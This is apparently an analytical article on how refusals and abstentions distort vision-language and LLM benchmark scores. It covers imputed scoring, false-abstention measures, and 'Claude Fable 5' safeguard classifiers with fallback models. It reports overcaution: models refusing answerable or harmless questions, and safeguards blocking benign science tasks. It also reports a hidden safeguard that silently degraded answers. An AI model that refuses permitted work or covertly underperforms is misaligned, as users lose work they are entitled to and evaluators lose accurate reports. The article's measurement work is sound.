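Conditional scoring drops the refused questions, which amounts to assuming that the image would have helped on them only as much as on the others. This sets g in the formula to about 53 per cent for GPT-5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5 mini, more than double what the models scored when they guessed. Strict scoring errs in the other direction by a similar amount. For GPT-5, strict scoring gives a figure 2.8 points above the imputed one, and conditional scoring gives one 3.1 points below.

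Strict scoring also changes what the four outcomes mean. It puts a question in the "right only with the image" group if the model refuses it without the image and gets it right with the image. By the estimates above, such refusals make up about 29 per cent of that group for GPT-5 and about 48 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Most of them belong there, because the model could not have answered without the image. But about a quarter of the refused questions would have earned a point if the model had guessed.

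Strict scoring correctly measures how many more right answers a person gets by attaching the image. The imputed figure comes closer to measuring how much the image adds beyond what the model could have worked out or guessed from the text.

Refusals may also affect one of the paper's main findings, that the image effect for proprietary models varies sevenfold between professions. It ranges from 5.7 points for physicians to 39.8 for public health nurses, and both figures are averages over six models that include GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini under strict scoring. Xun and colleagues don't give refusal rates by profession, but refusals are probably more common on the nurses' questions, nearly all of which depend on charts, graphs or tables. If the two models refused half of those questions and would have guessed a quarter of them correctly, the nurses' average would be about four points too high. The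 spread between professions would still be large. (The nurses' figure also rests on only 36 questions.)

### Whether the forced guesses were near chance

To test forced guessing, Xun and colleagues resubmitted 746 refused questions, 260 that GPT-5 had refused and 486 that GPT-5 mini had refused. They told the models to choose a best guess even if they could not see the figure. GPT-5 got 25.0 per cent right and GPT-5 mini got 24.5 per cent. Most questions have five options, so random guessing would get about 20 per cent. Xun and colleagues conclude that the models were close to chance, and that the refusals came from real uncertainty rather than excessive caution about safety.

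"Close to chance" is a fair description of the size of the gap, but the gap is probably real. The percentages correspond to 65 correct answers out of 260 and 119 out of 486, which together make 184 out of 746, or 24.7 per cent. If every guess had a 20 per cent chance of being right, the standard error of the pooled figure would be

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 746) = 1.5 percentage points

The result is 4.7 points above the baseline, or 3.2 standard errors. Random guessing would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in 700 tries.

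That calculation treats the 746 guesses as independent, but they may not be, because both models could have refused many of the same questions. In the worst case, GPT-5 mini refused every question that GPT-5 refused, and the two models' guesses on those questions were always both right or both wrong. The standard error would then be 1.9 points, and the result would still be 2.4 standard errors above the baseline.

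The random-guessing baseline is a bigger uncertainty. A guesser has a 25 per cent chance on a question with four options, a 10 per cent chance on one that asks for two options out of five, and almost no chance on a calculation. Xun and colleagues do not say how many of each kind the models refused. Luck alone could explain the result only if the average chance were close to 25 per cent, which would require nearly all of the refused questions to have four options. That seems unlikely because, for example, only 15 of the 185 questions with pictures as options have four options, and the rest have five. Questions with several correct options would pull the baseline below 20 per cent and make the models' guesses look better.

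If the baseline is 20 per cent, and the models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew about 6 per cent of the answers they withheld. They therefore lost little by refusing, which supports the view that most of the refusals were justified.

Comparing the refused questions with the attempted ones gives stronger support, and doesn't depend on the baseline. Without images, GPT-5 got 64 per cent of its attempted questions right and GPT-5 mini 62 per cent, against about 25 per cent of the refused questions for both. The models were clearly refusing questions that they were less able to answer from the text. (These figures imply a Refusal Index of about 0.5 for each, close to the best that Pan and colleagues found on SimpleQA.)

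The forced guess is weaker evidence of why the models refused than their written reasons are. A model that declined a medical question for safety reasons would also guess badly afterwards, because the figure would still be missing. A written reason that mentions the missing figure fits the situation and can be checked.

The second prompt may also lower the models' accuracy. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), a similar study of medical examinations, deliberately did not tell models when it had removed an image. It cites a finding by Asadi and colleagues (2025) that models do markedly worse when told to guess without an image than when allowed to assume that one is present. The forced guess in JMed48k uses the first kind of prompt, while the ordinary run without images is closer to the second. If the same happened here, 25 per cent underestimates what the models could have got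 right in the ordinary run, and the imputed image effects are slightly too high.

Two smaller irregularities affect the rate. The paper describes the percentages as accuracy on replies that contained a prediction, but they match accuracy over all 260 and 486 questions. Leaving out the 21 replies that still had no usable answer would raise them to 26.0 and 25.1 per cent. Xun and colleagues also found another 67 refusals when they updated their answer-extraction code after the forced guess, but they did not resubmit them.

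None of this changes the general conclusion much, but it does affect which model ranks first. GPT-5's imputed effect is below Gemini 2.5 Pro's only if GPT-5's forced guesses are right more than about 22 per cent of the time. If refusals were credited at the 20 per cent baseline, GPT-5 would score 20.7 and lead again. GPT-5's measured rate comes from 260 guesses and has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 20 to 30 per cent, so the true rate could be above or below 22 per cent.

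The image effects also have sampling error. Xun and colleagues report no error bars, but the shares of questions in each outcome imply a standard error of about one point for each of these models. The imputed gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is only 0.3 points, so they are best treated as tied. GPT-5 mini's position depends less on the exact rate of correct guesses. It falls behind Gemini 2.5 Pro if more than about 13 per cent of its forced guesses are right, and the measured rate is well above that. However, the resulting gap of 2.3 points is still not much larger than its likely error.

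### Gemma 4's uncorrected replies

There is at least one exception to the statement that other models almost never refused. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, failed to answer many questions when the images were missing, according to an appendix. It also has the largest image effect of any open model in the study, at 14.7 points.

Xun and colleagues looked at 121 questions whose options are pictures. Without the images, about 22 per cent of Gemma 4's answers were null (the answer field had no value). Another 22 per cent contained short stock phrases in Japanese, such as "cannot determine without image". The stock phrases are plainly abstentions, but the null answers could be either abstentions or technical failures.

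Some null answers may occur because the model reaches its token limit before answering. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), this happened to a smaller version of Gemma 4 in 2,103 of its replies to questions without images, where the limit was 10 tokens. The researchers ran those questions again with a limit of 64. Xun and colleagues do not say whether anything similar happened in their test.

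These two groups may not include all the non-answers. On the 185 picture-option questions with a fixed number of options, Gemma 4 got 6.5 per cent right without the images, compared with 20.4 per cent expected by chance. If 44 per cent of its replies were non-answers and the rest were random guesses, it should have got about 11 per cent. GPT-5 mini got 8.1 per cent on the same questions, a score that Xun and colleagues attribute to its refusals.

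They did not correct Gemma 4's score, because they had not measured its refusal rate on the other questions with images and its wording was less consistent than GPT-5's. A correction could be small. If Gemma 4 failed to answer 44 per cent of the 223 picture-option questions and refused nothing else, crediting those replies at 25 per cent would lower its image effect by about one point, to 13.7. It would still lead the open models, just ahead of GLM-4.6V at 13.1. But a refusal rate of about 6.4 per cent across all 2,579 questions would bring it level with GLM-4.6V.

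This also complicates the comparison with GPT-5 mini. Gemma 4 appears to overtake it under conditional scoring, by 14.7 points to 12.2, but Gemma 4's figure still includes refusals counted as errors, while GPT-5 mini's does not. Xun and colleagues could resolve this by classifying all 2,579 saved replies that Gemma 4 gave without images and then resubmitting the refusals.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) grades what a model does when the image is missing or wrong, instead of inferring its use of images from a drop in accuracy. Models are shown the right image, a blank one, and real images that do not match the question. A second model checks whether each reply acknowledges the problem with the image. The paper reports how often a model answers as if an invalid image were valid, and how often it wrongly declines when the image is the right one.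 An abstention that correctly reports a missing figure counts as a success.

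## Unanswerable questions: when a refusal is the right answer

Xun and colleagues removed the images from exam questions but kept the official answers, so a model that correctly reported that the figure was missing scored zero. Other tests include questions that a model cannot answer from the image or text, and the reference answer to these is to abstain. These tests credit refusals deliberately, whereas some scoring code does so by mistake.

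A model that refused every question would score zero on an ordinary test but 100 per cent on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions. Evaluators therefore also need to measure *false abstention* (refusing a question that has an answer) and decide how to combine it with the score on unanswerable questions.

### MM-UPD and dual accuracy

Miyai, Yang and colleagues combine them by pairing questions. Their vision-language benchmark MM-UPD, introduced in *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024), has 2,095 multiple-choice questions with no valid answer, which fall into three kinds. The examples below are invented, and all start from a photograph of a red bus, the question "What colour is the bus?" and the options red, green and blue.

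| Kind | What changes | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | The correct option disappears | The options are green and blue | 820 |
| Incompatible answer set | The options come from another question | The options are Paris, Rome and Madrid | 919 |
| Incompatible image | The image does not fit the question | The photograph shows a bowl of fruit | 356 |

When a question about the colour of a bus has an absent answer, the model has to work out from the photograph that the bus is red and then notice that red is not an option. It can detect an incompatible answer set, such as a list of cities, without looking at the photograph, but it has to look to detect an incompatible image.

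Each kind of unanswerable question may need a different method. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) made the open model LLaVA-1.6 abstain more appropriately by adjusting internal features associated with answering and abstaining. This worked best on questions with incompatible answer sets or images. When the correct option was absent, rejecting low-confidence answers remained competitive. A single average over all three kinds could hide these differences.

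MM-UPD pairs every unsolvable question with a solvable version. *Dual accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. Here are the results for three invented models on 100 pairs.

| Model | Solvable versions right | Unsolvable versions right | Average | Dual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
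| Never refuses | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Refuses selectively | 70 | 60 | 65 | 30 to 60 |

A plain average ranks a model that always refuses above one that never refuses. Dual accuracy gives both zero, because each gets one question in every pair wrong.

The selective model's dual accuracy depends on how often its correct answers and correct abstentions fall on the same question pairs. If every correct abstention were paired with a correct answer to the solvable version, dual accuracy would be 60%. If the two overlapped as little as possible, it would be 30% (70 + 60 − 100). An evaluator therefore can't calculate dual accuracy from the two separate percentages and has to save the results for each pair.

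Refusing at random doesn't help much either. A model that refuses with probability r, and is always right when it answers, succeeds on both the answerable and unanswerable versions of a question with probability r(1 − r), which is never more than a quarter. Miyai and colleagues make this harder with circular evaluation, asking each question several times with the options rotated and requiring the model to succeed every time. With three orderings of each version, a model that refused by tossing a coin would need the right result on all six tosses, which happens on average once in 64 pairs.

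The main drawback of dual accuracy is that it can never be higher than accuracy on the solvable versions. A model that is poor at reading images but excellent at noticing unsolvable questions will still get a low score, so reports also need to give accuracy on the solvable and unsolvable versions separately.

### Four labels for a reply

A refusal can earn credit even if the model has not identified what is wrong with the question. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) therefore sort replies by the reason given. A language model, Qwen3.5, assigns each reply one of four labels.

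| Label | Meaning | Type of non-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted answer | Commits to an answer, even a hedged one | None |
| Evidence-based refusal | Declines because the image does not support an answer, or because the question is ambiguous or rests on a false premise | Abstention |
| Safety-based refusal | Declines because the request is harmful or not allowed | Policy refusal |
| Generic refusal | Declines without a clear reason | Unclear |

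A separate flag marks mixed replies, which contain both refusal language and a real attempt to answer. An invented example is "The photo doesn't show where she is going, but she is probably on her way to work."

Suresh and colleagues tested three small open models on 900 questions about 176 images, all from MoHoBench, a benchmark of visually unanswerable questions. They first gave each model only the image and the question. Then they added one of three instructions, either before or after the question:

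- The evidence instruction told the model to refuse, and explain why, if the image did not contain enough evidence or the answer was uncertain.
- The safety instruction told it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. None of the questions was harmful.
- The general instruction told it to refuse requests that "should not be answered", with no further detail.

The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused.

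| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 26.6 | 34.7 |
| Evidence, before the question | 40.9 | 65.4 | 65.0 |
| Evidence, after the question | 33.3 | 57.3 | 79.9 |
| Safety, before the question | 27.1 | 32.9 | 33.1 |
| Safety, after the question | 24.2 | 26.8 | 32.3 |
| General, before the question | 55.3 | 57.4 | 56.2 |
| General, after the question | 47.0 | 45.0 | 62.0 |

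Without the evidence instruction, all three models answered most of the unanswerable questions. Adding it raised their refusal rates by 19 to 45 percentage points, with no change to the model, the image or the question.

The instruction also affects the ranking. InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are tied when the evidence instruction comes before the question, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B leads by almost 23 points when the instruction comes after. With the general instruction before the question, all three models are within about two points of each other. Comparing refusal rates from two papers that use different prompts would therefore tell us very little.

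InternVL3-2B refused nearly twice as often when the safety instruction came before the question, although that instruction told it to answer harmless requests normally. Only 12 of its 900 replies gave safety as the reason. Just mentioning refusal seems to make this model refuse more.

Overall refusal rates can also hide changes in individual replies. The same safety instruction lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but 21.8 per cent of its replies changed label. Some answers became refusals, some refusals became answers, and some refusals came with a different reason.

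The mix of questions also affects the refusal rate. About a third of the 900 are subjective or philosophical, and without an instruction Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused only 6 per cent of these, compared with 71 per cent of the questions with a false premise. Refusing may not be the right reply to a subjective question, since a model could reasonably offer a view and say that it is one. Without the subjective questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate would be 49 per cent instead of 35.

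### Replies that refuse and answer at once

Training increased refusals much more than instructions did, but it also produced many mixed replies. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, InternVL3-2B refused 99.7 per cent of the questions when the evidence instruction came first. The flag marked 30.8 per cent of the same replies as mixed.

The study is unclear about how to count replies that mix an answer with refusal language. Its written definition counts them as attempted answers, but another passage treats the "mixed" flag as independent of the label. In this condition, the judge flagged 277 replies as mixed but labelled only three replies as attempted answers, so it must have labelled at least 274 mixed replies as refusals. Under the written definition, the refusal rate would be about 69 per cent instead of 99.7 per cent.

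MoHoBench also has no answerable versions of its questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate. To check for this, Suresh and colleagues asked the trained models to describe each of the 176 images. None of them refused, which rules out a model that refuses everything. But describing a picture is much easier than answering a specific question about it, so the check could miss much false abstention.

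### False abstention in VisionTrap

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding check, with 1,500 questions about 300 images of impossible scenes, animals fused with objects, and fictional characters. One question, about a picture of a robotic horse, is "What does this mechanical horse consume to keep its machinery operational?" The correct reply is the number 5, which stands for abstaining.

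The models then received 1,000 answerable questions from VQA v2.0, a widely used test about images, and could abstain in the same way. These are the results for the two models at the extremes when the questions had no answer options.

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused (%) | Answerable questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 96.7 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 15 |

LLaVA refused answerable questions just as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals carried no information about which questions had answers. It looks far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the unanswerable questions are scored alone. Subtracting the false abstention rate from the correct abstention rate gives Gemini 2.5 Flash 45 points and LLaVA about zero. Any model that refuses without regard to the question gets zero on this measure, however often it refuses.

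LLaVA's result may partly come from following the prompt's format. Even without answer options, the prompt includes the instruction to "just write the option number", and the only number listed is 5, the code for abstaining. When the prompt listed four options, all of them wrong, LLaVA abstained on no more than 4 per cent of the questions in any category.

The options affected the other models too. On the fictional characters, GPT-4.1 abstained 14 per cent of the time with options and 79 per cent without them. Saadat and colleagues take this to mean that models recognise unanswerable questions better when no options constrain them. That seems likely, but the awkward prompt probably accounts for some of the increase.

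### Gemma 4 without images

A test can also contain unanswerable questions but give no credit for refusing them. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) showed models two photographs of the same scene and asked, among other things, which of two objects was closer to a third. They then asked four open models the same questions without the photographs.

| Model | Accuracy with images (%) | Accuracy without images (%) | Refusals without images (of 300) |
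|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3 | 1.7 | 293 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 85.3 | 63.7 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 80.7 | 55.3 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 8B | 77.0 | 54.7 | 0 |

Gemma 4 had by far the lowest accuracy without images because it nearly always replied, appropriately, that it could not answer without them. The other three models never refused. Random guessing between two objects would score 50 per cent, so most of their correct answers could be luck.

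In another task, the models had to decide whether two photographs contradicted each other. Without the images, Gemma 4 refused all 300 questions and scored zero. With them, it scored 50.3 per cent, no better than chance. Strict scoring would therefore give it an image effect of 50 points on a task where the images did not help it.

However, Gemma 4 didn't refuse consistently. When asked to count objects in photographs it had not received, it gave a number for all but 21 of 700 questions. One possible reason is that the counting prompt required a single integer "and no explanation", which left little room to report the missing photographs. The prompts for the other tasks also set a strict format but did not rule out an explanation.

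### RefusalBench: refusing for the right reason

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests refusals in text and also requires the model to give the correct reason for refusing. It tests models on retrieval, where a model receives one or more documents and answers from them.

To build the single-document test, they chose 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly. Four language models then altered the questions or documents, following a catalogue of 176 instructions for introducing a flaw. There are six kinds of flaw:

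- ambiguity, such as a "bat" that could be an animal or sports equipment
- contradiction, such as two different figures for the same revenue
- missing information, such as a company profile that leaves out the chief executive's name
- a false premise, such as a question about a "Mars division" that does not exist
- the wrong level of detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the document gives two salaries
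- a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts cannot settle

Each flaw comes in three strengths. At the mildest, the question is still answerable, so a refusal counts as a false abstention. At the other two, the correct response is to refuse. All four models had to approve every alteration. A human expert then checked 180 alterations from each test and accepted 93 per cent of the single-document sample and 88 per cent of the multi-document sample. The finished single-document test has 1,600 questions, and the multi-document test has 1,506.

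A model must either answer or return a code for the kind of flaw that makes the question unanswerable. *Refusal accuracy* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model refuses with the right code, so a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the single-document test, at 73.0 per cent, but scored 36.1 per cent on the multi-document test, where DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4 per cent.

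Even these multi-document figures look somewhat generous. A third of the unanswerable questions in that test have a false premise, so a model that returned the false-premise code every time would have a refusal accuracy of 33 per cent. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Amazon's Nova Premier all scored lower, between 26 and 28 per cent, although a model that always returned that code would get no credit on the answerable questions.

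Models often treated every flaw as missing information. On the single-document test, GPT-4o chose the right code for 98 per cent of the questions where information was missing, but for less than 52 per cent of each other kind. It seems to have been much better at noticing that a question was flawed than at identifying the flaw.

On the single-document test, GPT-4o refused 62.8 per cent of answerable questions and missed 4.3 per cent of the refusals it should have made. OpenAI's o4-mini was less cautious, with 17.8 per cent false refusals and 21.5 per cent missed refusals. Across the models, those with fewer missed refusals tended to have more false ones.

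The figure of 62.8 per cent means that small defects in a document often stopped GPT-4o from giving an answer it could have found. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o refuses most ordinary questions, because it had answered all the original questions correctly, and the answerable ones in the test contain a mild flaw deliberately added to induce a refusal.

Some of the reference reasons are also disputable. In an example from Muhamed and colleagues, the original question is when the East India Company took control of India, and according to the document, the company gained a foothold there in 1611. The altered version replaces the company's name in the question with "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, so the expected code is ambiguity. But gaining a foothold isn't the same as taking control, so the document doesn't support the original answer of 1611 either. A careful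 model could reasonably report a false premise or missing information, but it would get no credit.

### An "unanswerable" option and an unprompted refusal

VisionTrap gives models a number to use for abstaining, and RefusalBench gives them a set of codes. Miyai and colleagues add an instruction that encourages models to acknowledge when a problem is unsolvable. People rarely include such options or instructions when they ask a question, so a model that recognises an unanswerable question in a test might still answer it in ordinary use.

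*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) measured the difference with VAD-R, a benchmark of questions about natural photographs, half of them unanswerable. In one test, the models answered each question directly, with no mention of abstaining. In a separate test, they judged whether the question was answerable, yes or no. The table counts a "no" in this second test as a refusal.

| Models and questions | Asked directly, refused (%) | Asked to judge, refused (%) |
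|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, unanswerable questions | 11.4 | 78.0 |
| Eight open models, answerable questions | 0 | 22.8 |
| Three closed models, unanswerable questions | 16.3 | 94.9 |
| Three closed models, answerable questions | 2.0 | 31.6 |

Asking for a judgment made the models more cautious on all questions, including those they could have answered, but it also made them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Correct abstentions minus false ones rose from 11 points to 55 for the open models and from 14 to 63 for the closed models, which a general increase in caution would not produce.

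The information needed to abstain also appears to be present when a model answers directly. He and Chen computed a simple score from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B just before it began its reply. The score ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when the model had to judge answerability, yet the model usually answered the unanswerable questions anyway. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, likewise describe a persistent gap between how well multimodal models reason about flawed requests and how they behave.

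An explicit option can also produce abstentions for other reasons. Its mere presence can attract them, as Ling and colleagues found on logic questions.

Superficial cues are another possible reason. He and Chen trained a small classifier on a model's internal representation of MM-UPD's questions and options, without the images. It correctly predicted whether a question was solvable 90 per cent of the time, and almost always for one of the three kinds. This is hardly a defect for incompatible answer sets, since the mismatch is in the text. But it means that a model could do well on much of MM-UPD without understanding the images. TUBench, another benchmark, has the opposite problem. It includes pictures of tables with some cells blanked out, and for one kind of question the picture alone revealed the answer over 99 per cent of the time.

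On VAD-R, the closed models recognised 95 per cent of the unanswerable questions when asked to judge whether they could be answered, but refused only 16 per cent when simply asked to answer them. A published abstention rate therefore means something different depending on which way the models were asked. Cues in the wording are unlikely to explain the gap, because He and Chen removed the questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable, which reduced a text-only classifier to chance.

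## Claude Fable 5: refusals imposed by safeguards

Many refusals by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, came from separate programs that blocked requests because of their subject, not from the model itself as in most of the tests described so far. These are policy refusals, and on some benchmarks they were common enough to determine the model's rank.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards, as do the 5.1 versions that followed. In Fable 5, the public version, *classifiers* (programs that sort text into categories) screen requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its replies, and work on frontier AI models. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead, as a *fallback*.

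Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), justifies the safeguards by the damage that misuse could cause, particularly in cybersecurity. It acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, and says they trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

The fallback rate on benchmarks depended on the subject. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, but on only 2 per cent of those in GDPval-AA, its test of practical work. These rates are consistent with Anthropic's figure, since people probably ask fewer graduate-level science questions than benchmarks include.

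### How a block reached the evaluator

What an evaluator saw depended on how they used the model. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes three arrangements:

- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answered automatically, and a notice named the model that had replied.
- Through the API, the interface that other programs use, the default was a refusal with no answer. Developers could turn on a fallback.
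- In some other Anthropic interfaces the fallback was always on, and the software logged each switch as a separate event.

According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code, the coding tool in which some evaluators ran the model, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in its event log. The answer itself contained no sign that Opus 4.8 had written it, so an evaluator who had saved the answers but not the log could not have re-scored the test.

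According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a refusal as a normal response rather than an error. If a safeguard blocks the response before any output, the content is empty. One field gives "refusal" as the reason the response stopped, and another usually gives the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology.

When a safeguard refuses a request, code that checks only for server errors will find none, extract no answer and award zero. *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software, warns that nothing distinguishes this zero from a real failure at the task. If a fallback model answers instead, the software records which model it was, but the API does not report the policy area that triggered the refusal. An evaluator who wants to know whether the biology or the cybersecurity classifier caused the switch has to run the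 test without a fallback.

A long task involves many requests, and once a conversation has fallen back, the API can send later requests straight to the second model for about an hour. In Anthropic's own runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial after a fallback. Opus 4.8 may therefore have done almost all the work on a task that "fell back", or Fable 5 may have done most of it.

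For the first few days, one safeguard was invisible. When it detected work on frontier AI models, it changed the model's capabilities at runtime instead of blocking the request. A weakened answer would have looked like an ordinary mistake, so no scoring rule could have told them apart. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a statement in which Anthropic called its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic replaced them with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

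### What evaluators did with the blocked requests

Evaluators disagreed about whether an answer from Opus 4.8 should count towards Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis counted it, producing a *blended score*. Vals AI, another testing firm, published a blended score and a second one in which every refusal counted as a failure. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, also reported the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone.

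| Evaluator | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index, blended | 64.9 |
| Vals AI | Vals Index, blended | 75.14% |
| Vals AI | Vals Index, refusals as failures | 74.92% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks without a fallback | 22.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks with a fallback | 17.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Composite | 22.0% |

Fable 5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index with a score of 64.9, almost five points ahead of the best model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Opus 4.8, the fallback model, got between half and two thirds of the diverted tasks right, its answers added roughly four or five points to Fable 5's score. Strict scoring could therefore have brought Fable 5 level with GPT-5.5, though this estimate is rough because the index gives its component tests different weights.

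On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5's lead looks safer. Fable 5 scored 53 per cent, and its safeguards diverted 9 per cent of the questions to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 came second, with about 46 per cent when tested alone. If it did equally well on the diverted questions, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would have kept first place without them.

Agents' Last Exam gives the most detail, but its figures, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports them, do not fit together. The article puts the share of tasks that Fable 5 refused at about 35 per cent. The composite should then be

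0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0 per cent

The reported composite of 22.0 would require a fallback on only about 15 per cent of the tasks. The 35 per cent figure may count something else, such as tasks that a classifier blocked in at least one of several runs, but the article doesn't explain the difference. Until someone reconciles the two percentages, it is safer to treat the composite as approximate.

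GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 per cent of the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone and 24.0 per cent overall, so the diverted tasks cannot have been much harder for GPT-5.5 than the others. Fable 5 would probably have passed about the same share of the diverted tasks as of the rest. If so, the switch to Opus 4.8 lowered the pass rate on the diverted tasks by around five percentage points.

This approach also avoids one fault of conditional scoring, because both models are scored on the same tasks, those that Fable 5's classifiers did not flag. But Fable 5's safeguards then determine which tasks count toward GPT-5.5's score, and removing the biology and security tasks makes the test different from the one its designers wrote.

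The differences between the top scores may also be noise. According to Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test, version 1.1 has 122 reference tasks. With that many tasks, a pass rate of 22 per cent has a standard error of almost four points, about twice the gap between the two models' composites.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, published no results for Claude Fable 5 because it would not submit its private questions under Anthropic's new rule of keeping prompts and replies for 30 days. Readers could easily mistake the missing results for another effect of the classifiers.

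### Why the Vals Index barely moved

The scoring rule matters more on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, than on the Vals Index, whose two versions differ by only 0.22 points.

| Model and treatment of refusals | Tester | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 94.1 |
| Fable 5, blended | Vals AI | 93.18 |
| Fable 5, refusals as failures | Vals AI | 55.56 |

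The change of rule moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point gap between the two Vals AI scores is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 got right after Fable 5 had refused. Under the blended score, 6.8 per cent of the questions were wrong, so the refusal rate must have been between 37.6 and 44.4 per cent. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89 per cent of the questions it answered itself.

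The score of 55.56 per cent mostly reflects how often the classifiers intervened, rather than a mediocre grasp of science. The blended score is also misleading as a measure of Fable 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 supplied about 40 per cent of the correct answers.

An index is a weighted average of test scores. If test *k* has weight wₖ and loses dₖ points when refusals become failures, the index loses

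w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

points. Suppose that an index gives ten tests equal weight, and that one loses 37.6 points while the other nine stay the same. The index falls by less than four points, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the model lost a little everywhere or failed in one subject.

The Vals Index fell by 0.22 points, much less than four. Counting correct fallback answers as failures cannot raise any test's score, so no gain elsewhere could have offset a loss on GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond could therefore have had a weight of at most 0.6 per cent, and in practice the index does not measure performance on those questions. It can still be a good summary of the professional tasks it covers, but a chemist cannot use it to estimate how often Fable 5 will refuse.

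Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names the tests that the fallback mainly affected: GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the broad knowledge tests MMLU Pro and MMMU. This list is more useful than the second index score because it shows which results need checking. (The paper gives the blended index as 75.15 per cent and DeepLearning.AI's article gives 75.14, a difference due to rounding.)

Averaging even two categories can make a large drop in one of them look moderate. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and brought it back in July with added safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two releases on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test with two parts. The score fell from 61.33 to 59.33 per cent on the part Mercor calls integration, and from 69.67 to 50.33 per cent on the other, which involves finding faults in software from the records it produces while running.

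The overall score after the return was 54.8 per cent, the unweighted average of the two parts. The same average for the first release would be 65.5 per cent. Fable 5 kept first place despite losing almost 11 points, but someone choosing a model to diagnose faults would learn little from that ranking.

### Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, with classifiers that it said blocked fewer harmless requests. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results with two fallbacks available, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also reports a second set of scores, which counts any task that used a fallback as a failure.

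| Test | Blended (%) | Fallback tasks as failures (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 | 12.21 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 | 5.99 |
| Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 | 1.02 |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29 | 54.33 | 0.96 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67 | 5.83 | 0.84 |

The effect was largest on SRE Bench (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). Of its 262 tasks, 195 (74 per cent) involved a fallback, so Fable 5.1 handled only 67 by itself.

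| Tasks | Passed | Total | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 28 | 67 | 41.8 |
| With a fallback | 32 | 195 | 16.4 |
| All, blended | 60 | 262 | 22.9 |
| All, fallback tasks as failures | 28 | 262 | 10.7 |

There are good reasons to doubt that the 67 tasks are a fair sample of the 262. Unless they are, it would be wrong to treat 41.8 per cent as Fable 5.1's real ability and the other figures as distortions.

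The classifiers flag tasks by subject, so the 195 flagged tasks probably contain far more security work than the other 67. The low pass rate with a fallback could mean that the Opus models are worse at this work, that the flagged tasks are harder, or both.

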